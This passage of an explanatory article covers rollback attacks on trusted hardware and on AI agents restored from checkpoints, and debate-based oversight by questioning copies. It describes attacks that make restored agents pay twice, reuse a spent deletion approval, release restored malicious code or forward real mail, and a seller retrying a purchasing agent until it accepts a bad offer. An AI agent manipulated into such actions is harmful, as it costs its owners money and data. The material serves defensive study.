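- **The program advances the counter first.** The counter moves to 8, but the power fails before the program saves its new state. Every state on the disk has the value 7 or lower, so the program will reject all of them forever.
- **The program saves its state first.** The disk now holds a state with the value 8, but the power fails while the counter is still at 7. The state from before the guess still matches the counter, so an attacker can restore it and guess again as if the first guess had never happened.

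With the second order, the program could withhold its answer until the counter has advanced. But Parno and colleagues point out that an attacker may already have learned the answer from how long the program took or how large its new state is, and could then cut the power whenever the guess was wrong.

*Ariadne*, by Strackx and Piessens, sets out what a solution must guarantee. The program must never accept an old state as current. Once it has accepted an input, it must either continue with that input or stop for good. A loss of power must never leave it permanently stuck.

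### How Memoir saves and recovers

Memoir (Parno et al., 2011) protects a small program that runs on a computer whose operating system may be hostile. The computer keeps the program's encrypted state on its ordinary disk, and a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), holds a short record that only the protected program can change.

Instead of counting requests, Memoir summarises them. After each request, it computes

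new summary = Hash(old summary, request).

The summary always has the same short length, but nobody can feasibly find a different list of requests that leads to it. Let h7 be the summary after seven requests. If the eighth request is to check the password 4711, the update runs as follows:

1. The computer makes sure its disk holds the latest saved state, which contains h7, and writes the request "check 4711" to the disk.
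2. It starts the protected program and supplies the state and the request.
3. The program checks that nobody has altered the state and that h7 matches the summary in the security chip.
4. The program computes h8 from h7 and the request, and writes h8 to the chip.
5. It checks the password, then returns the answer and a new encrypted state that contains h8.
6. The computer saves the new state.

Now suppose the power fails after step 4 but before step 6. The chip holds h8, while the disk has only the old state with h7 and the request. A simple counter would leave the program stuck here. Memoir recovers in three steps:

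1. The computer supplies the old state and the request "check 4711" again.
2. The program hashes h7 together with the request and gets h8, which matches the chip. This proves that it had already accepted this request from this state.
3. It checks 4711 again and returns the same answer and the new state that was lost.

An attacker who cut the power on purpose and now submits "check 4712" learns nothing, because the hash does not match h8. If the power fails before step 4, the chip still holds h7 and the program starts the update again. The attacker can then change the request, but learns nothing by doing so, because the program has not yet begun to check the first password.

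Recovery is safe because the program is deterministic. It computes its random bits from a seed in the saved state, so running the same request twice gives the same result. To learn anything new, an attacker would have to change the request, and the summary in the chip prevents that.

In tests, this protection added 76 milliseconds to each request, 43 for writing the request to disk and 33 for updating the chip. Wear was a bigger problem, because the chip's memory was expected to survive only about 100,000 writes. A program that handled one request per second would use these up in less than 28 hours. The chip also had built-in counters, but the specification required them to support only one increase every five seconds.

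A faster version of Memoir keeps most of its record in a register that does not wear out, and writes to the chip's permanent memory only twice each time the computer starts. It saves 17 milliseconds per request, but the register loses its contents when the power goes off, so the computer needs a backup power supply to give it time to store the record.

Memoir relies on the security chip, the software that isolates the protected program, and the program itself. It assumes the attacker cannot carry out sophisticated hardware attacks. Anyone who could rewrite the chip's record, as Skorobogatov rewrote the phone's memory, would defeat it. Memoir also cannot stop the computer's owner from switching the program off.

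### Keeping the record on other machines

Other computers can also keep the record. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system for Intel's SGX, a processor feature that runs programs in protected areas called enclaves, which the operating system cannot read or alter. When a program updates its state, its machine sends a new counter value to a group of other machines and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, the program gets the latest value from the group and rejects any saved state with an older one.

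An update takes one to two milliseconds on a fast local network, according to Matetic and colleagues, and doesn't wear out a chip, but the program depends on several processors and a working network. *ROTE* states that an attacker can violate integrity only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state.

The size of the group matters. The blog Decentralized Thoughts (2023) argues that ROTE needs 3f + 1 machines if it is to stay both safe and available when up to f of them fail or roll back. To see why three machines are too few for f = 1, call them A, B and C. The group must keep working when one machine doesn't answer, so two confirmations have to be enough:

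1. A and B confirm the value 8, while C still has 7.
2. The attacker rolls B back to 7 and delays all messages from A.
3. The program restarts and asks for the latest value. B and C both answer 7, so it accepts an old state.

With four machines, the program can wait for three answers. Any two groups of three share at least two machines, and the attacker can roll back only one, so at least one machine will report 8.

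The program's users can keep the record instead. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that uses the combined memory of a service's clients to detect rollbacks. It also addresses forking, in which a dishonest host runs two copies of a program from one saved state and shows each group of clients a different history. The system needs no special counter, but the clients have to take part in the checking. If a host kept two groups apart permanently, they could not compare their histories.

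### Tolerating a reset or detecting it

Derived randomness lets a program tolerate resets, whereas counters and outside records let it detect them. The two approaches protect different things:

| | Derived randomness | Counters and outside records |
|---|---|---|
| After a reset | The program continues with random bits that depend on the new messages | The program recognises the old state and refuses it |
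| What it needs | A secret key and a pseudorandom function | Memory that the attacker cannot restore, or other machines |
| Cost | A little extra computation | 76 milliseconds per request in Memoir, one to two in ROTE |
| Signing keys and witnesses | Protected, if the protocol is suitable | Protected as long as the record survives |
| Limits on guesses | Not protected | Protected as long as the record survives |
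| Restoring a genuine backup | Works normally | Fails unless the designer has provided for it |

Ristenpart and Yilek applied the first approach to cryptographic operations in general by hedging them with HMAC, a standard function. They added this to OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, with very little loss of speed, and the modified library works with existing software on the other end of the connection.

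This would have protected Apache's signing key, but it would have done little to prevent the repeated RSA keys. A program that generates a new key usually has no message or other changing input to mix in, so repeated random bits still give a repeated key. It needs new random bits, so it has to be told that a restore has happened.

Neither derived randomness nor a notice to the random number generator can enforce a limit on guesses or queries. Parno and colleagues built a password checker that demands a longer password after three wrong guesses. An attacker who could roll back the checker could guess indefinitely. They also built a database that adds random errors to its statistics and limits the number of queries. An attacker who could roll back the database could collect enough answers to average out the errors.

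A sensible design uses derived randomness everywhere, because it takes little computation and still works if the outside record fails. The design also detects resets where a program must enforce a limit or avoid repeating an action. Neither method reverses what a program has already done elsewhere, such as sending a payment, and a restored program may do it again.

Cloud providers can offer reset detection as a shared service. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) describes one that handles several thousand requests per second with a delay of 30 milliseconds when it uses Microsoft's Azure Table for storage. Protected hardware does not detect resets automatically. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that such hardware protects a program only while it runs. Once the power is off, someone can replace the program's stored state with an older version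 undetected. Operators still build rollback protection separately for each application.

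## How AI agents are restored and queried again, and what has gone wrong

AI agents are especially likely to repeat a payment or other action after a restore, because developers restore them routinely and let them act on other people's systems. An agent may also act differently the second time, since a language model can give different replies to the same text.

### Where an agent's state lies

An agent combines a language model with a framework, which is ordinary software that sends text to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. Each of these actions is a tool call. The agent's state lies in several places, and a restore affects them differently:

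| Part | What it contains | What a restore usually does |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produced | Nothing, because using the model does not change them |
| Conversation | Instructions, replies, tool results and progress | Returns it to an earlier point |
| Files | Code and documents the agent works on | Returns them in some systems |
| Running processes | Programs and the contents of their memory | Returns them only if the whole machine was saved |
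| Sampling randomness | Random numbers that help choose the words of a reply | Nothing, because the model's server draws new ones |
| Outside world | Bank accounts, mailboxes and other services | Nothing |

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save and restore agents. Some restore only the framework's own records, mainly the conversation and the agent's progress. Others restore project files, and a few restore a whole machine with its memory and running processes, but none of the 12 can restore the outside world.

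### What users can resend, edit and restore

The simplest way to rewind an agent is through the text of its conversation, which requires no saved state. The model usually receives the whole conversation with every request, so anyone who controls that text can send it again, edit an earlier message or continue it in several directions.

Frameworks for building agents make restoring them more convenient. Wu and colleagues describe how LangGraph divides a task into steps and saves a checkpoint after each one. A user can resume from the latest checkpoint, or go back to an earlier one and replay or branch from there, which reruns all later model and tool calls. CrewAI, by default, saves a checkpoint whenever an agent finishes a task, and it does not repeat finished tasks after a restore.

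Coding agents also save copies of files. Cline, which works inside a programmer's editor, lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, copies files before it changes them. Its rollback command restores those files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation, so the conversation may still include work that no longer exists in the files.

Many agents run in a sandbox, an isolated machine that a developer can rent in the cloud. According to E2B's *Sandbox snapshots*, a developer can save a running sandbox with its files and memory and start many new ones from that state. E2B suggests doing this before risky operations, or to explore several approaches in parallel. Modal's *Snapshots* describes memory snapshots that produce an exact clone, with all processes still running, and cheaper snapshots of files alone. Tensorlake's *Snapshots* describes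 the same two options, with files alone as the default. Blaxel can also roll a sandbox back in place, so that it keeps its name and web addresses but loses everything it wrote after the snapshot.

### Do copies share random numbers?

A single request can create up to 100 running copies of a sandbox, according to E2B's *Sandbox forking*. Each copy starts with the same processes and loaded variables. Neither of E2B's two guides mentions random numbers, and whether the copies get the same ones depends on the program's source of randomness.

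Programs that ask the operating system for random bits are mostly safe. Firecracker is software that runs small virtual machines. According to Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*, it changes a machine's generation ID after a restore, which prompts recent versions of Linux to update their random number generator. Copies get different random bits except in the short interval between the restart and this update. From Linux 6.8, programs can wait for a signal that the update has finished.

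Copying a program from a snapshot is not safe if the program keeps a random number generator in its own memory, because the copies can produce the same random numbers. For example, if an agent's program starts Python's standard random number generator before a developer makes 100 copies, and each copy then picks ten files at random to test, all 100 will pick the same ten. Firecracker offers no general solution and recommends against using such generators before a snapshot.

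Modal's *Memory Snapshots* warns that random values drawn before a snapshot also repeat when it is restored. AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises creating identifiers and secrets only after a copy has started. AWS also supplies a modified version of OpenSSL that works with snapshots. Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, points out that many systems use random identifiers as database keys. Two copies that produce the same key could overwrite each other's records.

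Not every provider has solved the problem. In a March 2026 discussion on Hacker News, the developer of a sandbox service wrote that its copies still shared the state of their random number generators and that a fix was planned. This is an informal comment about one product, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Copies that share all their random bits may still behave differently. An agent usually gets its replies from a model on another server, whose random choices don't depend on anything in the sandbox.

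### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same reply

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the highest-scoring token. It needs no random numbers, so in theory it always gives the same reply to the same text.

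In practice, an agent restored to the same state and given the same input may not produce the same output. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks. The outputs varied, even though the settings should have made them identical.

Rounding is a major cause, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explain. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1 and four terms of 0.004 to get a token's score:

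- **Starting with the 1:** 1 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, and so does every later step. The score is 1.00.
- **Starting with the small terms:** They add up to 0.016, and 1.016 rounds to 1.02. The score is 1.02.

If another token has a score of 1.01, the model picks it in the first case but not in the second. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so one changed token can alter the rest of the reply.

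The order of the terms can change because the processors (GPUs) that run these models split long sums into parts. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes research by He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the split depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The reply a user gets can therefore depend on how busy the service is. The same paper also summarises a study by Yuan and colleagues, who compared 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%. For models that write out long chains of reasoning, the outputs diverged on nearly every problem, within about the first 100 tokens.

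When the wording of an answer changes, the meaning often stays the same. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found different wording in about 1% to 7% of outputs at temperature zero, but a language model used as a judge rated the answers equivalent more than 99% of the time. Small differences still matter for payments, because a bank that compares reference numbers treats a reference with one changed character as new. Users also may not be able to choose temperature zero, which GPT-5 did not offer when *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) tested it.

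By 2026, engineers could remove much of this variation from models they ran themselves by using batch-invariant calculations, whose result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. *CoRun* (2026) found that these calculations can cut the number of tokens a server produces by up to 74%. Faster methods are appearing. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. Their deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as their standard settings, while the new method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Getting identical replies from different types of GPU remains a separate problem.

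Even with deterministic calculation, a restored agent would repeat its reply only if the model received exactly the same text. A new timestamp or a different error message could change what the agent does. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that designers should control how the model's variation affects the official state of a process, and that the model doesn't have to be deterministic in every run. For an agent that makes payments, this means ensuring that retrying a payment can't send the money twice.

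### A second payment after a restore

Online services commonly recognise repeated requests by a reference number. If a program crashes after sending a payment and sends it again with the same reference, the bank can ignore the second request. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, showed how a restored agent can defeat this protection:

1. The framework saves a checkpoint before the payment.
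2. The agent creates a random reference and sends $500 to Bob.
3. A faulty reply from another service makes the agent crash.
4. The framework restores the checkpoint, which contains no record of the payment or its reference.
5. The agent creates a new reference and sends another $500.

The bank sees two valid payments with different references. If Bob controls the service that sent the faulty reply, he can cause the crash on purpose.

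Zheng and colleagues tested the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. The experiment was small and used only one model. If the true rate were 70%, ten duplicates in a row would occur about 3% of the time. But the result is plausible for any agent that creates its reference after the checkpoint, because a random reference is supposed to differ each time it is generated. Even deterministic calculation would not help if the reference came from a separate random number generator.

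Zheng and colleagues also collected user reports of repeated tool calls, emails and charges involving 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Claude Code and Cursor. None of the 12 ensured that each tool call took effect exactly once. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that the framework could run actions again and said this was hard to fix. Google warns in the documentation for its Agent Development Kit that rewinding a session does not undo its effects on other systems. The reports show that duplicate actions occur outside the laboratory, but not how often. Some of the duplicates had causes other than a restore, such as an ordinary retry.

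### An approval that works twice

A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token as proof. The agent deletes the data. A dishonest employee then restores the agent to the moment just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The restored agent has the token again and doesn't remember using it.

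Whether this works depends on the server that receives the token. In the experiment, the agent reused a spent approval in both of two attempts when the server checked only the token's digital signature, but a server that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt. Two trials are very few, but the outcome follows from how the server works. The signature is genuine both times, so a server that keeps no record of earlier uses can't tell the second use from the first.

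The example also depends on a token that doesn't specify which customer it covers. If the manager's signature included the first customer's name, a server could reject the second deletion without keeping a list. But it would still need a record to stop someone from repeating an approved payment to the same person.

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, also called ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and keep a log of irreversible actions. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new tool call with the log:

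- If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent gets the old response and the action does not run again.
- If the purpose differs, the defence blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, the defence tells the agent before it makes the call.

They did not implement this defence, so its effectiveness is unknown. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or that an attacker could trick it. For example, the model would have to distinguish an accidental repeat of a $500 payment from a second payment that the user wants.

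### Five failures after a correct restore

Wu and colleagues studied a wider range of failures. They ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, which gave 1,735 executions, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint in each. The tasks came from two collections for testing agents, TerminalBench and AgentBench. They looked for five types of failure:

| Failure | Example | Executions |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent remembers checking a file, but the file is back to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
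| The checkpoint combines parts from different moments | The conversation records a passed test, but the saved code is from before the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes an employee who has since left | 11.4% |
| The agent takes a different path when it runs again | A random selection of tests misses a defect that the first selection found | 67.7% |
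| The restore removes the record of an outside effect | The agent requests a second password for a service and loses track of the first | 2.3% |

These failures can all happen without anyone tampering with a checkpoint. Every restored part can be genuine, but the parts may never have existed together. Counters and records in secure enclaves detect an old state that someone presents as current, but in these failures the user or framework restores an old state on purpose.

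Wu and colleagues demonstrated three attacks that exploit such combinations. In Hermes, a rollback restored malicious code that the agent had removed. The agent still had the result of a security check on the cleaned version, so it released the code as safe. In Cline, the agent had permission to forward mail from a test mailbox. After a restore, it repeated the request while the mail service had a real mailbox selected, so it forwarded real mail. In LangGraph, the attack caused a double payment under a single approval.

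The failures differ between systems because the systems save different things. The table shows the number of executions, out of 347 per system, in which each failure occurred:

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 |
| Parts from different moments | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 |
| Changed outside world | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 |
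| Different path | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 |
| Forgotten outside effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 |

E2B avoids the first two failures because it saves the sandbox's files and memory at the same moment. But its agents still took a different path in about half the executions, so a more complete snapshot doesn't make an agent repeat its decisions. The systems save checkpoints at different times, and Wu and colleagues caution against using the figures to rank the systems' security.

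Vague wording in the saved state adds to the problem. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on the situation, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. An agent that plans to delete all files "older than now" may delete more after a restore than before it. Writing down the exact time would prevent this.

### What the percentages measure

Wu and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-v4, to decide which differences mattered. The same model also ran the agents. It read the task, the program and the execution record, then labelled parts of the agent's state and output as security-relevant. It did this before the restore, so the result couldn't influence the labels. The 67.7% figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of restores are dangerous.

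The definition of "security-relevant" was broad, covering anything whose change could make the task fail or alter its outcome. If an agent sorted a list in the wrong order on its second attempt, the error could count as a security failure even if it harmed nobody and no attacker could benefit.

Wu and colleagues also replayed each relevant part of an execution three times to look for different paths, so the result is not the probability that a single replay diverges.

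They checked all the results by hand and agreed with the automated system in 99.5% of cases. This suggests that the system applied the definitions reliably, but not that the failures it found would cause harm. They also chose 30 of the failures and built an attack for each, and all 30 attacks succeeded. These attacks assumed that the agent was following instructions written by the attacker. If the 30 were typical, most of the failures could be exploited under that assumption. The percentages do not show how often real attackers have this much influence, or how often a restore would happen when it would help them.

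The low 2.3% figure for forgotten outside effects is no more reassuring, because most of the tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, and few made lasting changes through an outside service. An agent that handles payments all day has many more opportunities to fail in this way.

### Act first or record first

To study outside effects directly, Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources such as cloud servers. They tested both possible orders for the action and the record of it, and caused a failure between the two steps each time:

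- **Act first, then record.** The agent sends the payment but fails before saving that it has done so. After a restore, it may pay again. This order went wrong in 90 of the 96 workflows.
- **Record first, then act.** The agent saves that it has paid but fails before sending the payment. After a restore, it may never pay. This order went wrong in 93 of the 96 workflows.

The percentages are high because every run failed at the worst possible moment, so they don't measure how often this happens in normal use. They still show that changing the order doesn't solve the problem. The same problem arises when a program has to update both a hardware counter and its saved state.

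The agent therefore needs help from the service it is using. For payments, the framework can create the reference number and save it in a checkpoint before the agent pays. A restored agent then sends the same reference, and the bank can recognise the repeat. The framework has to insert the saved reference into the request, because the model might write a new one. The bank also has to keep a record of the references it has accepted, and some services that agents use don't keep one.

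## Which cryptographic lessons apply to AI agents

Smart cards and restored agents are similar enough to compare, but they fail in opposite ways. A smart card loses its secret because it repeats itself after every reset. A restored agent is safe if it repeats itself exactly by sending its old payment reference, and the risk is that it will send a new one.

Nobody appears to have published a proof that applies resettable zero-knowledge to AI agents. The links drawn here between the two fields are therefore inferences unless a source is cited, and nobody appears to have tested them on real agents.

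### The parts of the model in an agent

| In the cryptographic model | In an AI agent | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Secret or witness | A password, a price limit or private instructions | Often nobody has defined exactly what must stay hidden |
| Random tape | The random numbers that help choose the words of a reply, and any that the agent's programs draw | A restore usually brings new ones |
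| Next-message function | The model and its framework, which turn the conversation so far into the next reply or tool call | Rounding can change the result |
| Reset | Restoring a checkpoint or sending an earlier conversation again | A restore may return only some of the agent's parts |
| Outside record | A bank's list of references, a log or a hardware counter | The prover in the definition has none |

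The random tape is the most important difference. Wu and colleagues describe each step of an agent as a pair (a, ξ), where a is the operation, such as asking the model whether to accept an offer, and ξ is everything that can vary, including the model's random choices and the replies of outside services. A checkpoint saves the agent's state but not ξ, so the same operation can turn out differently after a restore. In the definition by Canetti and colleagues, the tape is fixed, so only the verifier's messages can vary.

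Partial restores are a further difference, because the cryptographic proofs do not cover a party that combines an old conversation with newer files.

The prover in the definition also checks that the transcript it receives contains its own earlier messages. An agent usually continues from whatever conversation it gets, even if someone has edited its replies. A framework could attach an authentication code to each reply, as stateless protocols do with their saved state. This would expose edited replies, but an old, unedited conversation would still pass.

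### Old bits for a new question, new bits for an old task

The reset card answers a new question with its old random bits, so an attacker can combine the two answers. The restored agent fails for the opposite reason. It draws new random bits for an old task, so it creates a new reference and the bank pays twice.

A pseudorandom function can help with both problems. It gives unrelated outputs for different inputs, which protects the card, and it always gives the same output for the same input, which can protect the payment. Suppose the framework computes each payment reference as

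reference = f(key, payment details).

The framework computes the same reference for "invoice 318, Bob, $500" before and after a restore, even if the checkpoint has no record of the payment, so the bank recognises the second request as a repeat. The framework doesn't have to save each reference before it pays, because it can recompute the reference from the key and the invoice.

If the reference depends on the time of the request, it changes after a restore and Bob gets paid twice. If it depends only on "Bob, $500", next month's payment looks like a repeat and Bob doesn't get paid. In the defence Zheng and colleagues propose, a language model has to make the same choice, separating details that change from run to run, such as timestamps, from details that show intent, such as the amount and the recipient. Using an invoice number avoids most of this difficulty.

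Derived references only help with accidental repeats, and only if the bank keeps a list of the references already used. They would not stop a dishonest employee from reusing an approval for a different customer, because changing the customer's name in the input produces a new, valid reference.

### An agent that accepts a bad offer 5% of the time

Suppose an agent buys supplies for a company, and a seller asks $900 for something worth $700. The agent's replies vary, and it accepts this offer 5% of the time. The seller can restore the agent after each refusal and try again. If the agent draws new random bits each time, the seller's chance of at least one acceptance in n tries is 1 − 0.95^n:

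| Tries | Chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 90 | 99% |

Wu and colleagues call this "retry amplification", and they found no general mechanism for limiting repeated rollbacks in the frameworks they reviewed. The seller only has to wait for a mistake, whereas in the search for a secret price limit, every answer was correct and the seller learned from each one.

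Now suppose the model's server derives its random numbers from the exact conversation, using a secret key. If the agent refuses an offer once, it will refuse the same wording after every restore. But "I can do $900" and "My price is $900" are different inputs, so they produce different random numbers. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, a seller who tries 50 wordings again has a 92% chance of at least one acceptance.

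Derived randomness can even make things worse. Once the seller finds a wording that works, it will work after every restore and on every copy of the agent that has the same key and the same conversation up to that point. With fresh randomness, the same words would usually fail the next time.

The card also gives an attacker a new draw for every new commitment. This is safe because each draw has only a negligible chance of helping the attacker, far below 5%, and the overall chance stays negligible even after a very large number of tries.

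In this respect, the agent is more like a verifier than a prover, because accepting a bad offer resembles accepting a false proof. A verifier that derives its questions from the conversation has to make them long for the same reason.

The agent's designer could likewise try to reduce the 5%. If the agent had to approve each offer three times with independent draws, the chance of accepting the bad offer would fall to 1 in 8,000, and the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds would be only 0.6%. But the three decisions may not be independent, because a message that misleads the model once may mislead it three times. The agent would also reject more good offers. If it accepts a good offer 95% of the time, it would approve it three times in a row only 86% of the time.

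### Grouping offers that mean the same

To stop the seller from gaining by rewording, the framework could reduce each offer to its terms, such as item, price and delivery date, and derive the random numbers from those terms. Every wording of the $900 offer would then get the same numbers.

Keeping the random numbers the same isn't enough if the model still reads the seller's message, because a more persuasive message can raise the model's score for "yes" and may lead it to accept. To prevent this, the model would have to decide from the terms alone.

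The seller can also change the terms slightly, for example by asking for $900.01. The framework could round prices to the nearest $10, so that tiny changes don't produce a new draw. It could also use one draw for all prices. If the agent is less likely to accept higher prices, this gives it a fixed limit for the whole negotiation. The seller then can't keep trying for a lucky draw, but it can find the limit by asking about different prices.

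A program also has to decide which offers are equivalent. Exact rules work for prices and dates, but clauses about returns or liability are harder to classify. If a language model groups the offers, the seller can try to mislead that model instead.

### Making the other side commit first

In the protocols of Canetti and colleagues, the verifier's first message fixes everything the verifier can send later. A seller could similarly commit to its offer before the agent replies, and the agent could derive its random numbers from that commitment.

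This protects the agent less than grouping does. Every commitment includes random bits, so the seller can make 50 different commitments to the same $900 offer and get 50 draws. The commitment only prevents the seller from keeping the agent's reply to one message while trying different versions of the next message.

To limit the number of draws, the commitment must be stored where restoring the agent can't change it. For example, a marketplace could accept one sealed offer from each seller and refuse to replace it. A restored agent would receive the same offer and derive the same random numbers from it. The protection comes mainly from the marketplace's record, just as a limit on passcode guesses depends on a counter. The seller must also name its price before hearing from the agent, so the exchange becomes a sealed bid rather than a negotiation.

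The four approaches compare as follows, if the model's calculations are reproducible and different inputs give independent results:

| Source of the agent's random numbers | Seller's chance with 50 tries of the same words | Seller's chance with 50 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh randomness | 92% | 92% |
| The exact conversation | 5% | 92% |
| The terms, with the decision based on the terms alone | 5% | 5% |
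| One offer recorded by a marketplace | 5% | 5%, because the record doesn't change |

### What an agent loses by repeating itself

Developers often restore an agent so that it will try something else. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains why randomness helps here. An agent that forgets may need to choose randomly, while one that remembers everything and faces no opponent never needs to.

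Suppose a file is in one of two folders, and an agent checks one folder before each restore. If it derives its choice from the same conversation every time, it always checks the same folder and never finds a file in the other one. With fresh randomness, its chance of missing the file ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The owner could add a branch number to the input to get a new choice for each attempt, but an attacker who controlled the branch number could get as many new choices as it liked.

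Forgetting can also help in a negotiation. *Conditional Recall* (2025) argues that an agent that credibly forgets past offers cannot use them to build a reputation, which may make bargaining more efficient. The proposal uses protected hardware and one-time programs to prevent anyone from rerunning the program undetected. An ordinary restored agent also forgets the offers, but the seller can rerun it unnoticed.

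### Premises that agents may not satisfy

The cryptographic results rest on assumptions that are reasonable for a smart card but often fail for an agent. A zero-knowledge proof has a precise goal, but an agent's owner may want to hide something as vague as "our negotiating position", which the agent could reveal through its tone or the questions it asks. Nobody can prove that the agent protects this until someone defines what counts as revealing it. The owner can avoid part of the problem by keeping some secrets out of the model. For example, a small separate program can hold a signing key and give the model only finished signatures.

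There is also no agreed simulator for an agent, meaning a program that would reproduce the agent's conversations from the permitted answers alone. If the model has read the secret, you could run a second copy that hasn't and compare the two conversations. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove that nobody else could find one.

A separate program solves this problem too, if it holds the company's $700 limit and gives the model only a yes-or-no answer on whether each price is acceptable. The simulator can then be the model itself, because anyone with the same answers could run the model and produce the same kind of conversation. The conversation therefore reveals nothing about the limit beyond what those answers reveal, however often someone restores the agent and whether or not its random bits repeat.

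Reproducibility is easier to fix, because owners who run their own models can use deterministic calculations. Without them, rounding can change an agent's reply even with derived randomness. If it turned a refusal into an acceptance in one of every 1,000 repeats, 50 restores would give the seller about a 5% chance of getting an acceptance. Owners could also store each reply outside the agent and return it when the same request arrives again, but an owner whose records survive restores could instead use them to detect the restores directly.

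Most of the people and services an agent deals with don't commit to anything in advance. A website can change between visits, and a customer can say anything next. Sealed bids work for simple transactions, but there seems to be no equivalent for open conversation. A seller who can restore the agent can therefore return it to the point just after a useful reply and try many messages from there.

Finally, the attacker in the definition has only black-box access, but anyone can download a model whose weights are public. The seller could try thousands of wordings on its own computer, without restoring the real agent, and send the agent only the best one. A secret key would hide the exact random numbers, but the seller might still find a wording that the model accepts 60% of the time instead of 5%. The agent's private instructions would give some protection by making the seller's copy less accurate.

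A well-designed cryptographic program stays secure even when everyone knows its code, as long as a short key remains secret. Nobody knows how to make an agent's resistance to manipulation depend on a key in this way.

### An overseer who questions earlier copies

Whoever runs an AI system can usually rewind it too. A company checking its own AI has the same power as an attacker who, as Bellare and colleagues put it, "can simply run the extractor". Rewinding is not guaranteed to recover a secret from a language model, because two of its answers don't have a fixed relationship like the one between answers in the square-root protocol. But the model's answers may still contradict each other, and an overseer can use those contradictions.

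*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this in debates. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Barnes and colleagues tested debate rules with human experts in place of the AI systems, and found that dishonest debaters often used ambiguous words to avoid being caught.

One of their questions was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's "displacement" increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could choose either meaning, depending on which step the opponent attacked.

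Under their rules, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made the argument:

1. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air.
2. The copy answers without knowing which step the honest debater will attack.
3. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the claim that the water spills.
4. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases.
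5. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the contradiction to the judge.

The dishonest debater is in the same position as a cheating prover in the square-root protocol, who can prepare for only one of the two challenges.

Barnes and colleagues also argue that, in theory, questioning copies lets debates settle much harder problems. It extends what an efficient judge can decide from problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, to problems in NEXP, whose solutions may be exponentially long.

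Suppose a dishonest debater gives the wrong result for a computation of about a million steps, and the record of each step is too long for the judge to read. The honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate about single bits of any step. The copies don't know what has been said since, so consistent answers amount to a commitment to the whole computation. The honest debater then repeatedly narrows the search to the half that contains an error, and reaches a single wrong step after about 20 halvings. The judge only has to check the few bits that this step uses.

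This argument assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows and can find errors in enormous computations. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that real debaters have limited computing power. A dishonest debater could present an argument so long that neither side can find its flaw, and questioning copies of the debater may not help if nobody knows what to ask. Later researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Newer debate protocols are designed to address it, but it's unclear how well they would work in practice.

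The rules allow a debater to put the same question to about ten copies of the opponent and show the judge any one of the answers. This only makes sense if the copies use fresh randomness, because copies with the same fixed random tape would all give the same answer. If a dishonest debater chooses between two meanings at random, ten copies will all agree only about 0.2% of the time.

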